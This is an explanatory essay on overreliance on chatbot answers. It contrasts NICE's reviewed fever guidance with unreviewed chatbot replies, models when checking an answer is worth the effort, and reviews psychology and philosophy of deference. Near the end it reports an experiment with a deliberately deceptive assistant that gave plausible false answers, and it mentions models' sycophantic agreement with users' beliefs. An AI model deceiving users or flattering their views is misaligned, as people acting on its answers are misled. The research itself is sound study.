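# Overreliance on unreviewed chatbot answers, and whether users can be brought to check them

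## What separates a private chatbot answer from reviewed guidance

Overreliance on AI means accepting an AI system's answer when it is wrong. Long before chatbots existed, researchers studied the problem in people who supervised automated machinery. People now face it at home when they use chatbots, programs such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Copilot that reply to typed messages in ordinary language. They ask about symptoms, tenancy disputes, pensions and plain facts, questions they might once have taken to a doctor, a lawyer or a reference book. They often ask in a private chat, where nobody else reads the answer before they act on it, so only the user is in a position to notice a mistake.

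The older source of such advice is reviewed guidance, typically a clinical guideline, which named experts check before an institution publishes it. A chatbot may well give the same advice in nearly the same words, but the advice is produced differently, and the consequences are different if it turns out to be wrong.

For example, a parent gave a feverish two-year-old paracetamol (acetaminophen in the United States) two hours ago. The child is still miserable, there is ibuprofen in the cupboard, and the parent wants to know whether the child can have both.

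### The question in a guideline

The National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) publishes England's national guidance on questions of this kind. NICE (2014) describes its procedure in a manual of more than 200 pages, last revised in October 2025. Work begins with a scope and a set of review questions specific enough to guide a literature search. An information specialist searches for relevant studies and logs the search strategies and results. A technical analyst appraises the studies and summarizes them in evidence tables, and for most guidelines an economist does the same for evidence on costs.

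The tables go to a committee of practitioners, researchers and people who provide or commission services. At least two members are lay people (patients, carers or members of the public with relevant experience). NICE staff join the discussion but have no vote. The committee drafts the recommendations, and NICE staff who had no part in the work check that each one has a valid link to the evidence.

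NICE next posts the draft on its website for outside review and invites comments from registered stakeholders, including patient groups, professional bodies, drug manufacturers and government departments. It does not routinely ask external experts for peer review. Stakeholders usually have six weeks to comment on a new guideline with 15 to 20 review questions, and two weeks for an update with only one or two. NICE undertakes to answer each comment, saying what it changed or why it changed nothing, and publishes the replies. A group of directors and senior staff then signs off the guideline. Stakeholders who commented may see the final text two weeks early so they can report any remaining substantive errors.

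The fever advice went through an earlier version of this process, with the consultant paediatrician Martin Richardson as chair. Chemist+Druggist's *Nice formalises guidance on analgesics in feverish under-fives* reports that NICE published a draft in November 2012 and the final text on May 22, 2013, with little change in between. According to a summary on Wired-Gov, a site that carries official notices, parents and professionals should continue either medicine only as long as the child appears distressed. They should consider changing to the other if the first does not help, but should not give both at the same time. They should consider alternating the two only if the distress persists or comes back before the next dose is due.

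After publication, NICE corrects a guideline if an error or unclear phrase puts people at risk, affects their care, significantly alters the meaning of a recommendation or damages NICE's reputation. It explains its decision to whoever reported the problem and notes the change in the guideline. It leaves smaller errors until the next periodic check. NICE's *Fever in under 5s* (2019), the current version, gives the year of each recommendation, so readers can see that the advice on thermometers dates from 2007 and the advice on Kawasaki disease, a rare inflammatory illness, from 2019. NICE has since noted beside a 2007 list of pneumonia signs that pulse oximeters, which measure oxygen in the blood, can read too high in people with dark skin. Anyone who doubts an older recommendation can check NICE's *Feverish illness in children* (2013), which contains the evidence reviews and committee discussions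 for the parts that the 2019 update did not change.

### The same question in a private chat

The parent who types the question into a chatbot gets a reply within seconds. *Large Language Models as Search Engines* (Sadeddine, Maxwell and colleagues, 2025) describes how such replies are produced. The provider's software joins the message to a pre-prompt, a block of standing instructions that steers what kind of answer the user gets. Many chatbots also search the web and attach pages that match the question. A large language model, a statistical model of text trained on a vast amount of writing, then generates a new reply by repeatedly predicting the next word from all the words before it.

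The attached pages may well include NICE's own. In that case the parent gets reviewed guidance, but the chatbot has selected from it and reworded it, and nobody has reviewed the result. Small slips at this step can matter. In *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), a study by the European Broadcasting Union (an alliance of public broadcasters) and the BBC, journalists examined chatbot answers to questions about the news. In one answer, Gemini said a coming British law on disposable vapes would make it illegal to buy them, when the law would ban their sale and supply. Changing "alternate the two medicines" to "give the two medicines" would be a similarly small slip.

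A chatbot can tailor its reply to the child's weight, the hour of the last dose and the other medicines in the house, and the parent can ask a follow-up question at two in the morning. No published guideline can do that. But the reply can only reflect what the parent thinks to type. NICE's guidance includes danger signs for every reader, such as a rash that does not fade under pressure, a child who will not stay awake, and blue or mottled lips, even if the reader came only to read about ibuprofen. A chatbot may or may not ask about these, and a parent who does not know the signs cannot tell from the reply that something is missing.

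When a parent asks a chatbot what dose of medicine to give a child, nobody else sees the reply before the parent measures out the dose. Another parent who asks the same question will get different wording and perhaps different advice, so there is no single text that a paediatrician could check for everyone. Usually nobody corrects the reply later, either. A company that finds a fault can retrain its model, which helps the next person who asks, but the old reply stays as it was and nobody tells the parent who acted on it.

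Chatbots also seldom decline to answer. The EBU and BBC counted 17 refusals across 3,113 questions, or 0.5%. A NICE committee that finds too little evidence can recommend further research instead, so readers learn that the experts do not know. A fluent chatbot reply doesn't show that evidence is lacking unless the model includes a caveat.

### Where reviewed guidance falls short

The guideline could still be wrong and the chatbot right. NICE acknowledges that errors are occasionally found after publication, and some recommendations rest on limited evidence. When a search finds no evidence, committees commonly decide by discussing what they consider good practice. The rule against giving both fever medicines at once is a cautious recommendation of this kind. bpacnz, which publishes advice for health professionals in New Zealand, kept the same rule because data on the combination's safety and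 benefits were still lacking.

Reviewed guidance also gets old, partly by design. NICE said in *Updating published clinical guidelines and correcting errors*, a chapter of an older manual, that it had to balance new evidence against the need for stability. It last reviewed the fever guideline in April 2025, chose not to update the section on identifying serious illness, and will look again if new evidence seems likely to change the recommendations. Old advice is therefore not necessarily out of date. Still, a reader in late 2026 is relying on a table of warning signs from 2013. A chatbot with web search could in principle find a study published the month before, but it might not weigh that study sensibly.

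The more common difficulty is probably that reviewed guidance doesn't answer the user's question. The fever guideline covers children under five whose fever has no obvious cause, and NICE states that it does not override decisions suited to the individual child. NICE has a version for parents, but on this question it mostly refers them elsewhere. NICE advises that a healthcare professional should explain how to use paracetamol or ibuprofen, and that parents should always follow the packet instructions. That is sensible advice for parents who can reach a professional, but many people cannot do so, or must wait until morning, or cannot afford it. Their alternatives to a chatbot are the packet leaflet, a web search or a guess, and a chatbot that is right most of the time may well be better than all three.

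### How often chatbot answers are wrong

Whether an unreviewed answer is good enough depends partly on the error rate, and no single figure covers all chatbots and all questions. The most informative recent measurement uses questions that are easy for people. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), which Google DeepMind released in November 2026, tested 18 models on 544 elementary questions. For one question, models had to count the coffee mugs in the foreground of a picture that had no steam rising from them. The five best models answered between 96% and 98% of questions correctly on a single try. At that rate, someone asking one such question a day would get a wrong answer about every four to seven weeks.

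The researchers also measured consistency. They arranged the questions in 136 families of four close variants, and a model passed a family only if it got all four variants right across repeated attempts (Rojas, 2026, *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability*). On this stricter measure, the top five averaged about 86%. They could solve every family at least some of the time, but not consistently. Weaker models did far worse. Among 12 representative models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, consistency scores ranged from 92.4% down to 18.6%. Users who don't know which model a free service is running can't tell where in that range it falls.

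Two features of the test limit how far its results apply to the parent. Kelly and colleagues kept a starting question only if at least one of five earlier models had missed it at least once in four tries, which makes the set harder for machines than a random sample of easy questions would be. And 73% of the wrong answers came from misperceiving images, such as miscounting objects or misjudging positions. In *HumanSightBench* (2026), a separate benchmark of 2,876 short questions about images, current models also made consistent errors on things that people see without effort. Such errors matter to a parent who photographs a rash or a dosing syringe, but much less to one who types a question. Most parents also cannot recognize a wrong interval between doses by looking at it, whereas anyone can count the mugs in the picture.

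The figure that most often appears in the press is older and measures something else. In October 2025 the EBU (2025) announced that 45% of AI answers about the news had at least one significant issue. One trade publication ran the story under the headline *Nearly half of AI-generated answers contain an error, finds EBU-BBC report*, which is not what the researchers had counted. Journalists from 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries had rated 2,709 answers on five criteria:

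- accuracy, including the accuracy of direct quotes
- sourcing
- the separation of opinion from fact
- editorializing, where the chatbot adds a point of view that the cited source lacks
- context

An answer counted toward the 45% if it had a significant issue on any one criterion. Sourcing was the most common problem, with significant issues in 31% of answers. An answer could fail on sourcing by citing a page that did not support it or by giving no source, even if every statement in it was true. Gemini raised the average, with significant sourcing issues in 72% of its answers, compared with 15% to 24% for the other three assistants.

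The study's accuracy figure, 20%, is its closest measure of wrong answers, and it was similar for all four assistants. Some of the errors could mislead someone making a decision. Perplexity, for example, reported that Czech law prohibits surrogacy, when the law neither prohibits nor explicitly permits it. But the 20% also includes misquotations, and it comes from questions about the news, many of them on fast-moving stories. Leaving sourcing aside, the EBU and BBC found significant issues in 48% of answers on whether Donald Trump was starting a trade war, but in only 9% on how many countries would host the 2026 World Cup. The study used the free versions available in May and June 2025, which are now several generations old. The share of BBC-rated answers with significant accuracy issues had already fallen from 31% in an earlier BBC round in December 2024 to 25% in this one.

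The best current models answer 96% to 98% of easy questions correctly, and the free assistants of mid-2025 had serious accuracy problems in about a fifth of their answers on the news. Neither figure measures accuracy on medical questions in late 2026. The first may overstate it, because a question about a particular child can be harder than counting mugs, and the chatbot may lack many of the relevant facts.

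### Accepting and rejecting answers

An error rate describes the chatbot. What happens to the parent depends also on what the parent does with the answer, and here the research has a vocabulary of its own. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, stress that reliance is a behavior, while trust is a state of mind. The two can come apart. A parent may distrust the chatbot and follow it anyway, because the child is crying and it is late. There are four possible outcomes:

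| | User accepts the answer | User rejects the answer |
|---|---|---|
| **Answer is right** | Appropriate reliance | Underreliance |
| **Answer is wrong** | Overreliance | Appropriate reliance |

Underreliance, the opposite of overreliance, means rejecting a right answer. Appropriate reliance means accepting right answers and rejecting wrong ones. This requires telling them apart, so it can be seen only over a series of answers. Someone who accepts everything a good chatbot says will be accepting right answers most of the time, without exercising any judgment.

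The distinction matters because it is easy to reduce overreliance without helping anyone. Suppose a chatbot gives 100 answers, of which 80 are right, and a user accepts all 100. The company then adds a warning that the chatbot can make mistakes. The warning makes the user more suspicious in general, so they now reject 30% of the answers, right and wrong alike. They avoid 6 of the 20 wrong answers but also reject 24 of the 80 right ones. The last row of the table below adds a different user, who also rejects 30 answers but has some way to identify the wrong ones.

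| | Right, accepted | Right, rejected | Wrong, accepted | Wrong, rejected | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts everything | 80 | 0 | 20 | 0 | 80 |
| Rejects 30% of everything | 56 | 24 | 14 | 6 | 62 |
| Rejects 30, mostly wrong ones | 68 | 12 | 2 | 18 | 86 |

The warning made the user more suspicious but no better at telling good answers from bad. The user accepted 14 wrong answers instead of 20, but correct decisions fell from 80 to 62. Of the 70 answers the user still accepted, one in five was wrong, the same share as before. A researcher who counted only accepted wrong answers would miss this and report that the warning cut overreliance by 30%.

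If a share *p* of answers is right and the user rejects a share *r* regardless of quality, the share of correct decisions is *p*(1 − *r*) + (1 − *p*)*r*, or *p* − *r*(2*p* − 1). Rejecting answers indiscriminately therefore lowers the number of correct decisions whenever the chatbot is right more than half the time, and the loss grows as chatbots become more accurate. If 97 of 100 answers are right, rejecting 30 of the 100 regardless of quality avoids about one wrong answer and discards about 29 right ones.

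Counting decisions this way treats accepting a wrong answer and rejecting a right one as equally bad, but often they aren't. An overdose, for example, is worse than a needlessly sleepless night. In the example, the warning would still reduce total harm if accepting a wrong answer did more than four times the harm of rejecting a right one. At 97% accuracy, the ratio would have to exceed 32. The table also assumes that every answer is either right or wrong, but Ibrahim and colleagues point out that a language model's output can be partly correct or a matter of opinion. A reply might give the right advice on alternating the medicines but the wrong interval between doses, and a parent who accepted all of it would be relying appropriately only on the advice about alternating.

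Automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's advice with less scrutiny than the evidence warrants, is a common explanation for why people accept wrong answers when better information is a few clicks away. The idea comes from research in the 1990s on people working with automated equipment, especially in aircraft cockpits, where crews sometimes followed a faulty aid even though their other instruments contradicted it. In 1997, the psychologists Raja Parasuraman and Victor Riley distinguished misuse of automation (overreliance) from disuse (underreliance) and treated both as failures. Unlike a cockpit aid, which does one job, a chatbot answers questions on almost any subject in the same assured prose. The crew also has instruments to compare the aid with, while the parent at home has to find another source.

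Verification means testing an answer against something other than the answer itself, such as a source, a calculation or a person. For an answer about ibuprofen, reading the packet or ringing a pharmacist counts, but asking the chatbot whether it is sure does not. People skip verification partly because it takes time, and they would need less of it if confidence were a good guide to truth. Calibration is the match between how confident someone is and how often they are right. A well-calibrated adviser who claims to be 90% sure is right nine times in ten. Ibrahim and colleagues describe current language models as poorly calibrated: they default to confident, fluent text and cannot reliably express uncertainty, so a fabricated statement can read just like a true one.

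Methods meant to make people check more, or check better, include nudges, cognitive forcing and AI literacy training. A nudge changes the interface to make checking more likely without teaching the user anything or removing a choice, for example by adding a button beside the reply that opens NICE's page. Cognitive forcing adds an interface step that makes the user think before accepting an answer, for example by having the parent write down their own answer first or wait before the reply appears. AI literacy training teaches people how chatbots work and fail, and how to question and check their answers. A parent who had taken it might ask the chatbot which warning signs it had left out.

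## When checking an answer is worth the effort

Checking takes time, and most chatbot answers are right. Before giving a child ibuprofen, a parent can read the packet leaflet in a few minutes, and it would be reckless not to. Someone who asks when a museum closes could check the museum's website too, but loses little by not bothering. Four quantities separate the two cases:

- *p*, the chance that the answer is wrong (in the earlier formula for rejecting answers indiscriminately, *p* was the share of right ones)
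- *d*, the share of wrong answers that a check would catch
- *L*, the loss from acting on a wrong answer
- *c*, the cost of the check, which is mostly the user's time

A user who never checks loses *pL* per answer on average. Checking each answer takes effort *c* and reduces the average loss to *p*(1 − *d*)*L*, because checks miss some errors. Checking therefore prevents an average loss of *pdL* per answer, and it is worth the effort when *pdL* is greater than *c*.

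Suppose a traveller asks a chatbot whether a ticket is valid on an earlier train, and will have to buy another for £50 if the answer is wrong. The chance of an error is 4%, and looking up the train company's conditions would catch 70% of errors. That takes five minutes, which costs £1.25 if the traveller's time is worth £15 an hour. The expected benefit of checking is 0.04 × 0.7 × £50, or £1.40, so checking is just worth it. With a chatbot that is wrong 1% of the time, the benefit drops to 35p and checking is no longer worth the time.

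Suppose a saver asks a chatbot whether moving a pension would forfeit a guarantee, and £20,000 is at stake. The same check is then worth £560 at the higher error rate and £140 at the lower one. Even with the more accurate chatbot, the saver could reasonably spend nine hours checking.

| Chance of error | Loss from an error | Benefit of checking | Expected cost if unchecked | Expected cost if checked |
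|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4% | £50 | £1.40 | £2.00 | £1.85 |
| 1% | £50 | £0.35 | £0.50 | £1.40 |
| 4% | £20,000 | £560 | £800 | £241.25 |
| 1% | £20,000 | £140 | £200 | £61.25 |

The rule leaves out some costs. *Delegation and Verification Under AI* (2026), a formal model of workers who hand tasks to AI, includes the cost of redoing a task after the worker finds an error. If the traveller needed another half hour to work out the right answer, catching an error would save £42.50 instead of £50. The check would be worth £1.19, which is too little to justify it. The rule also assumes that checking never leads anyone to reject a right answer. If the traveller misread the conditions and rejected 3% of right answers, at £50 each, the loss would average £1.44 and cancel the whole benefit of checking.

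### Better chatbots and fewer checks

When the error rate falls from 4% to 1%, the traveller stops checking, so every remaining error goes unnoticed. The traveller is still better off, because the expected cost per question, counting both time and mistakes, falls from £1.85 to 50p.

This holds for anyone who follows the rule, because the expected costs of checking and of not checking both fall as *p* falls, so the lower of the two must fall as well. But the number of wrong answers that people act on can rise. At an error rate of 3%, the check would save only £1.05, so the traveller would skip it and act on three wrong answers in every hundred, compared with 1.2 when using the worse chatbot and checking each time. The expected cost would still fall to £1.50, because the time saved is worth more than the extra errors cost.

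The saver with the pension has less room for mistakes. Someone whose habit of skipping checks on small questions spread to large ones could end up worse off when the chatbot improved. If the error rate fell from 4% to 2% and the saver stopped checking, the expected cost would rise from about £241 to £400.

Users or companies can also pay for a more reliable model instead of checking more. *Agentic AI and Hallucinations* (2025) analyzes this choice for services that buy access to a model and check its output. In a numerical example, one model gives a fabricated answer 20% of the time, and another does so 13% of the time but costs six times as much. If users who lose far more than others from an error make up less than about 26% of the market, the services do best to buy the cheaper model and check more. Above that share, the better model is worth its price. On a free chatbot, the company picks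 the model and the user does the checking, so no single party weighs the price of a better model against the effort of checking.

### What the user does not know

To apply the rule, the traveller needs to know how likely the chatbot is to be wrong about this ticket. Published error rates are averages over many questions, and a chatbot can answer one question correctly and fail on another that looks much the same. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (Gans, 2026) treats this as an information problem, in which users can find out roughly how good a model is overall but cannot see which questions it answers reliably.

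Gans illustrates the problem with a bridge that has two kinds of span, one 2 metres long and safe, the other 8 metres long and dangerous. An engineer who averages the spans gets 5 metres. But a person crossing the bridge spends 80% of the walk on the long spans, so the average length of the span they are on is 6.8 metres. If the person would accept an average of at most 6 metres, anyone relying on the engineer's figure would wrongly conclude that the bridge is safe enough.

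In the full model, the spans are gaps between questions the AI model already has answers to. These questions lie at random along a line with an average density of λ, so the average gap is 1/λ long. Inside a gap, the AI model estimates the answer from the known answers on either side, and its error is largest in the middle. The expected squared error in a gap is one sixth of the gap's length. A user's question placed at random is more likely to land in a long gap, and the gap it lands in averages 2/λ. The user's expected squared error is therefore 1/(3λ), twice the figure for a gap of average length. Doubling the number of known answers halves this error but leaves the ratio unchanged. A test that gives every gap equal weight would understate users' risk by half, but one built from a random sample of their real questions would not.

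Such a test would still give only an average. The traveller's 4% error rate could come from 80 easy questions in every hundred, with a 1% error rate, and 20 hard ones, with a 16% error rate. Checking every answer would still cost £1.85 per question. A traveller who could tell which questions were hard would check only those answers, reducing the cost to £1.13 per question. Gans finds that this kind of knowledge can make a chatbot worth using even when blind reliance would be a mistake. People can acquire it through experience, but slowly if the subject is broad and the errors are scattered.

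Confident prose, citations and an orderly structure do little to help a user decide whether to check an answer. Ibrahim and colleagues list citations and orderly structure among the features that make a language model's output resemble an expert's. They also point out that a system's ability to discuss almost anything can create the illusion that it is competent at everything. A user who has had fifty good answers about cooking may be just as confident in the system's answer about drug interactions, though the cooking answers are poor evidence that it is right.

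The value of *d* is also uncertain. The traveller's check isn't worth the effort if it catches less than 62.5% of errors, and many checks by laypeople probably catch fewer. Rereading the answer to see whether it sounds right will expose a contradiction or an absurd number, but rarely a plausible wrong dose. Looking up the dose on the packet is much better. A second website may not help if the chatbot took its mistake from it.

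People seem to take the effort of checking into account, even though they cannot calculate its benefit. Welzel and Vincent (2026), in *Overreliance in Writing Tasks*, summarize work by Vasconcelos and colleagues, who found that explanations reduced overreliance only when they made checking easier or more worthwhile than trusting the AI. Ibrahim and colleagues similarly describe people as having limited time and attention, and as accepting a model's output when a task demands more than they can spare. On this view, skipping a check is often reasonable when time is short, but it is a mistake when the user has badly misjudged the risk.

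### Rare errors are easier to miss

The model treats *d* as fixed, but it may fall as chatbots improve. Psychologists have found that people searching for something are more likely to miss it when it is rare, which they call the prevalence effect. In *Rare targets are often missed in visual search*, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) had volunteers search displays somewhat like the ones baggage screeners see. The volunteers missed 7% of targets when half the displays contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. Wolfe and his coauthors proposed that people who keep correctly finding nothing begin to give up each search sooner.

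Fleck and Mitroff summarized those figures in *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search*, but suspected a simpler cause. In 2007 they asked 20 young adults to look for a tool among toys, clothes, birds and other objects in 1,400 displays. Half the participants could press a key to correct their previous response. Among those who couldn't, the miss rate rose from 10% to 31% as the share of displays containing a tool fell from 50% to 2%. Among those who could, it rose only from 4% to 10%, which was not statistically significant. Many participants had evidently seen the tool but had already pressed the usual key for "absent".

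The low-prevalence effect does not seem to come only from hasty keypresses, a kind of mistake chatbot users could avoid by rereading an answer before acting on it. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* cites later studies that found the effect in trained radiologists, airport screeners and drivers watching for hazards, and describes it as hard to reduce. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people wanted much more evidence before reporting one, a shift of about 1.8 standard deviations, but their ability to tell targets from other objects did not reliably change. Small studies reported the largest shifts, which may be a sign of publication bias, so the true figure could be lower.

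Most of the rare-target conditions in that analysis had targets in 2% to 5% of displays, close to the error rates of the best current models on easy questions. But the shift was larger when participants learned after every display whether they had been right, and chatbot users seldom find out so quickly, if at all. In some classification experiments without feedback, people even broadened their idea of what counted as a target when targets became rare. The prevalence effect may therefore be weaker in a private chat than in the laboratory.

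Users may also be more likely to miss a particular kind of error if it is rare. *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, from the Association for Psychological Science, describes data from a game in which players screened luggage for 78 illegal items. Players spotted 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. A chatbot user may likewise watch for invented citations, which are notorious, but overlook a confusion between two medicines with similar names.

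Asking other people to check an answer does not always catch its errors. In *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026), an experiment with people who label data for AI systems, pooling several judgments usually reduced misses. Pooling failed in a condition where only 10% of items were targets and individuals missed more than half of them. If most people overlook the same error, a majority vote will not catch it.

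Unlike these participants, who all knew they were supposed to be searching, a chatbot user may never start. Research on complacency, meaning poor monitoring of an automated system that seems to be working, comes closer to this situation. In *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993), 40 people operated a simple flight simulator in four half-hour sessions. They steered and managed fuel by hand while an automated routine monitored the system for malfunctions, and they had to notice when the routine missed one. The routine's reliability stayed constant for some participants, at either a high or a low level, and switched between the two levels every ten minutes for others.

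After about 20 minutes, participants monitoring a system with constant reliability were substantially worse at noticing its failures than those monitoring one whose reliability varied. When monitoring was their only task, participants detected failures very efficiently whether or not reliability varied. The complacency therefore depended on having other things to do, as a parent with a crying child does. It also came from steady performance, and even a consistently mediocre routine could produce it. The simulator kept running, whereas a chatbot stops after each reply and leaves the user free to check it.

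If *d* does fall along with *p*, the value of a check falls faster than the error rate. Suppose the saver's check catches 70% of errors when 4% of answers are wrong, but only 40% when 1% are. At the lower error rate, the check is then worth £80, instead of the £140 it would be worth if it still caught 70%. That is still far more than £1.25, so the saver should keep checking, preferably by looking up the specific rule rather than scanning the answer for something odd.

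### The case for deferring to experts

People relied on answers they could not check long before chatbots existed. In *Epistemic Dependence* (1985), the philosopher John Hardwig argued that this is often rational, and for deeper reasons than a shortage of time. He starts by noting how many things he believes without having the evidence, for example that smoking causes lung cancer and that his car needs its carburettor rebuilt. He could imagine gathering the evidence for any one of these beliefs, but never for all of them.

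Hardwig argues that a patient who has no evidence for a diagnosis can still rationally believe it, if they have good reasons to think the doctor has conducted the inquiry needed to support it. In his view, this is true even if the patient could not carry out the inquiry, judge its quality or understand its results. Otherwise, he argues, the more a society knows, the less rational its members would become, since nobody can personally hold the evidence for everything they need to believe.

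Hardwig calls it a romantic ideal that responsible people should think for themselves and learn enough to assess what experts tell them. People can do this on a few subjects, but anyone who tried it on every subject would end up with cruder and less reliable beliefs than the experts could have supplied. A layperson may raise an objection that seems devastating, but only someone with the expert's training can tell whether it is. Hardwig even says that a patient whose doctors disagree should not read up on the illness and make a diagnosis. The patient can ask other doctors which opinion to trust, but that still means relying on an expert.

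Experts are in the same position outside their own specialties, and often within them. Hardwig describes a particle physics paper with 99 authors. Building the equipment took about 50 person-years, and collecting the data took perhaps another 50. Many of the authors would not have known how the team arrived at a particular number in the paper. If knowledge required each person to hold all the evidence, Hardwig argues, much of modern science would not count as knowledge.

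Hardwig allows exceptions to deferring to experts. A layperson may reasonably refuse to defer to an expert who has a stake in the matter, is lying or is covering for colleagues. If the best experts disagree, the layperson may have to suspend judgment. If the layperson cannot find out who the experts are, rational deference is impossible. Hardwig admits that laypeople are poor judges of expertise and that, even by asking the right questions, they might spot only a few of the more obvious quacks.

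The most disputed part of Hardwig's argument is his claim that the patient's reasons are not evidence for the diagnosis and show only that the doctor is in a position to know. Almassi (2007), in *Experts, Evidence, and Epistemic Independence*, agrees that people depend on experts but rejects the idea that they therefore lack evidence. The objection is plausible because if a doctor's diagnoses are usually right, learning what the doctor thinks makes that diagnosis more likely to be true, and most people would call that evidence. Kappel (2014), in *Believing on Trust*, also starts from Hardwig's cases and proposes how trust itself can justify a belief and make it knowledge. They disagree about why deference is rational, but neither reply requires laypeople to check everything themselves.

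### Deferring to a chatbot

Hardwig notes that even a lesser expert's opinion is better than a layperson's, and this part of his argument also applies to chatbots. If a chatbot is right about medicines far more often than a user's hunches are, a user who overrules it on a hunch will usually make things worse, whether or not the chatbot has a reputation to protect.

The argument for trusting the answer without consulting anyone else is weaker. Hardwig argues that a chain of appeals to authority must end with someone who has the evidence. When a chatbot accurately repeats NICE's advice on fever, the chain ends with a committee that examined the studies, but nobody has checked the model's rewording. When the reply has no traceable source, the user cannot tell whether anyone with evidence ever made the claim. A chatbot that finds several studies and compares them does something closer to an inquiry,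 though the user still has to trust that it did this well.

People trust thermometers, which have no evidence or reasons of their own, because someone has tested them. A chatbot's record on tests seems able to justify trust in the same way, but only up to a point. A thermometer that is accurate at 37°C will probably be accurate at 39°C, whereas Gans argues that a chatbot's accuracy can change sharply between similar questions. A good record therefore justifies the belief that an answer is probably right, but it is much weaker evidence about whether this answer is one of the exceptions.

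Reputation normally helps with the exceptions. A pharmacist who gives a parent the wrong dose may face a complaint, and a colleague may notice the mistake. Hardwig observes that bias and bad faith matter less among experts because their peers will find them out. But no peers read a parent's private chat with a chatbot. The company behind the chatbot has a reputation to protect, which gives it a reason to reduce its average error rate, but it seldom learns of a single bad answer, so this incentive has little effect on whether the particular answer a parent receives is correct.

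Human advice often lacks these safeguards too. No one reviews a neighbour's recommendation of a plumber, and Hardwig would believe a service station attendant who told him his oil was fine, without regarding the attendant as an expert. People sensibly accept such advice when little depends on it or when the source is well placed to know. Relying on a chatbot is therefore not irrational merely because no one has reviewed its answer. But without a reviewer, the user lacks one of the usual reasons for thinking that *p* is low in the particular case, which matters more as *L* grows.

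Hardwig's exception for experts with a stake in the matter also applies here. Ibrahim and colleagues warn that language models tend to be sycophantic, agreeing with what users already believe. If a parent writes that giving both fever medicines together is surely fine, and the chatbot agrees, that is weaker evidence than the same answer to a neutral question. A second opinion from someone who has not seen the conversation avoids this problem.

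Hardwig's argument gives the parent a reason to distrust their own hunch about the dose, but also a reason to ring a pharmacist, who is another expert to rely on and is far more likely than the parent to recognize a wrong dose. If every pharmacy is closed, the parent can look up the dose in the packet leaflet, but they can't use it to decide whether the child needs a doctor.

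## Experiments on how often people accept wrong answers

How often people accept wrong answers is hard to measure outside the laboratory, because someone has to notice each mistake first. Experimenters avoid this problem by deciding in advance which answers will be wrong. If they also choose at random who sees a wrong answer, they can be fairly sure that the answer caused any large difference in what people do next.

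### How often people follow a wrong answer

*Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (Shaw and Nave, University of Pennsylvania, 2026) reports three experiments on how often people accept wrong chatbot answers, with 1,372 participants. They attempted seven short puzzles in which the first answer that comes to mind is wrong. In the best-known puzzle of this type, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs 10 cents, but the correct answer is 5 cents, because a 10-cent ball would make the bat $1.10 and the total $1.20.

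The first experiment took place in a laboratory with 359 people. Of these, 121 worked on the puzzles alone, and 238 could open a chatbot, OpenAI's GPT-4o, beside each puzzle and were free to reject its answers. Hidden instructions made the chatbot give either the right answer or the tempting wrong one, with a short explanation. The choice was random for each person and puzzle, so about half of its answers were wrong.

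Participants opened the chatbot for slightly more than half of the puzzles. When they did, they followed 92.7% of its right answers and 79.8% of its wrong ones. People without a chatbot solved 45.8% of the puzzles. People with one solved 71.0% when it was set to give right answers, a gain of 25 percentage points, and 31.5% when it was set to give wrong ones, a loss of 14 points (15 in the paper's abstract).

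The 79.8% figure overstates the chatbot's influence. The chatbot's wrong answers were ones that people often reach by themselves, and participants working alone got more than half of the puzzles wrong, so some of those who gave its wrong answer would have given it anyway. The fall in accuracy is a better measure of the chatbot's effect, but it includes puzzles for which participants never opened the chatbot. If an unopened chatbot had no effect, reading a wrong answer lowered accuracy by about 27 points.

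The chatbot also made people more confident. Participants with access to it rated their confidence at 77.0% on average, compared with 65.3% for those without it. People whose chatbot was wrong more often were not significantly less confident.

*Overreliance on AI in Information-seeking from Video Content* (Møller, Pierri and colleagues, 2026) also found that participants' confidence stayed steady, in an experiment where they could have checked every answer on the same screen. The study asked 917 people in the United States and Britain nine questions each, in three rounds, about the Louvre robbery, the Olympic Games and the loss of the Titan submersible. Each answer was in one of three videos, none longer than four minutes. Some participants had only the videos. Others could also ask an assistant built on Google's Gemini 3 Flash, which had processed the videos. The assistant was helpful throughout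 for one group, but switched to plausible false answers in the last round for another.

Among people who skipped the relevant part of the longer videos, those with no assistant got about half of the questions right, those with a helpful assistant got about 85% right, and those with the deceptive assistant got about 20% right. Average confidence stayed near 4.5 out of 5 in every group.

The deceptive assistant reduced accuracy much less among people who had watched the relevant part. Their accuracy was 9.4 points lower on short videos, and 5.1 points lower on long ones, than that of people without an assistant. However, participants chose what to watch, and those who watched the relevant part may have been more careful in general, so the experiment cannot show how much watching alone protected them.

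### Cognitive surrender or reasonable trust

Shaw and Nave call the behavior they observed "cognitive surrender", meaning that people adopt an AI system's answer with minimal scrutiny instead of using their own intuition or reasoning. They contrast it with cognitive offloading, in which people hand part of a task to a tool, such as a calculator, but keep thinking about the result.

Shaw and Nave inferred surrender whenever a participant opened the chatbot, got a wrong answer and submitted it. By this measure, people surrendered on 73.2% of the occasions when they consulted the chatbot and it was wrong. But the experiments did not measure scrutiny directly, so someone who worked through a puzzle, made the usual mistake and then saw the chatbot agree would also count as having surrendered.

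Participants may also have had good reasons to trust the chatbot. Anyone who had used chatbots before would have expected this one to be right most of the time, and nobody could see the instructions that made it fail. Even with its errors, access to the chatbot helped on average. People with access solved about 51% of the puzzles, counting both those it got right and those it got wrong, compared with 45.8% for people working alone. If people behaved the same way at other error rates, access would raise accuracy whenever the chatbot was right more than about 36% of the time. Shaw and Nave partly agree, writing that cognitive surrender is "not inherently irrational", because deferring to a statistically better system can be the best policy.

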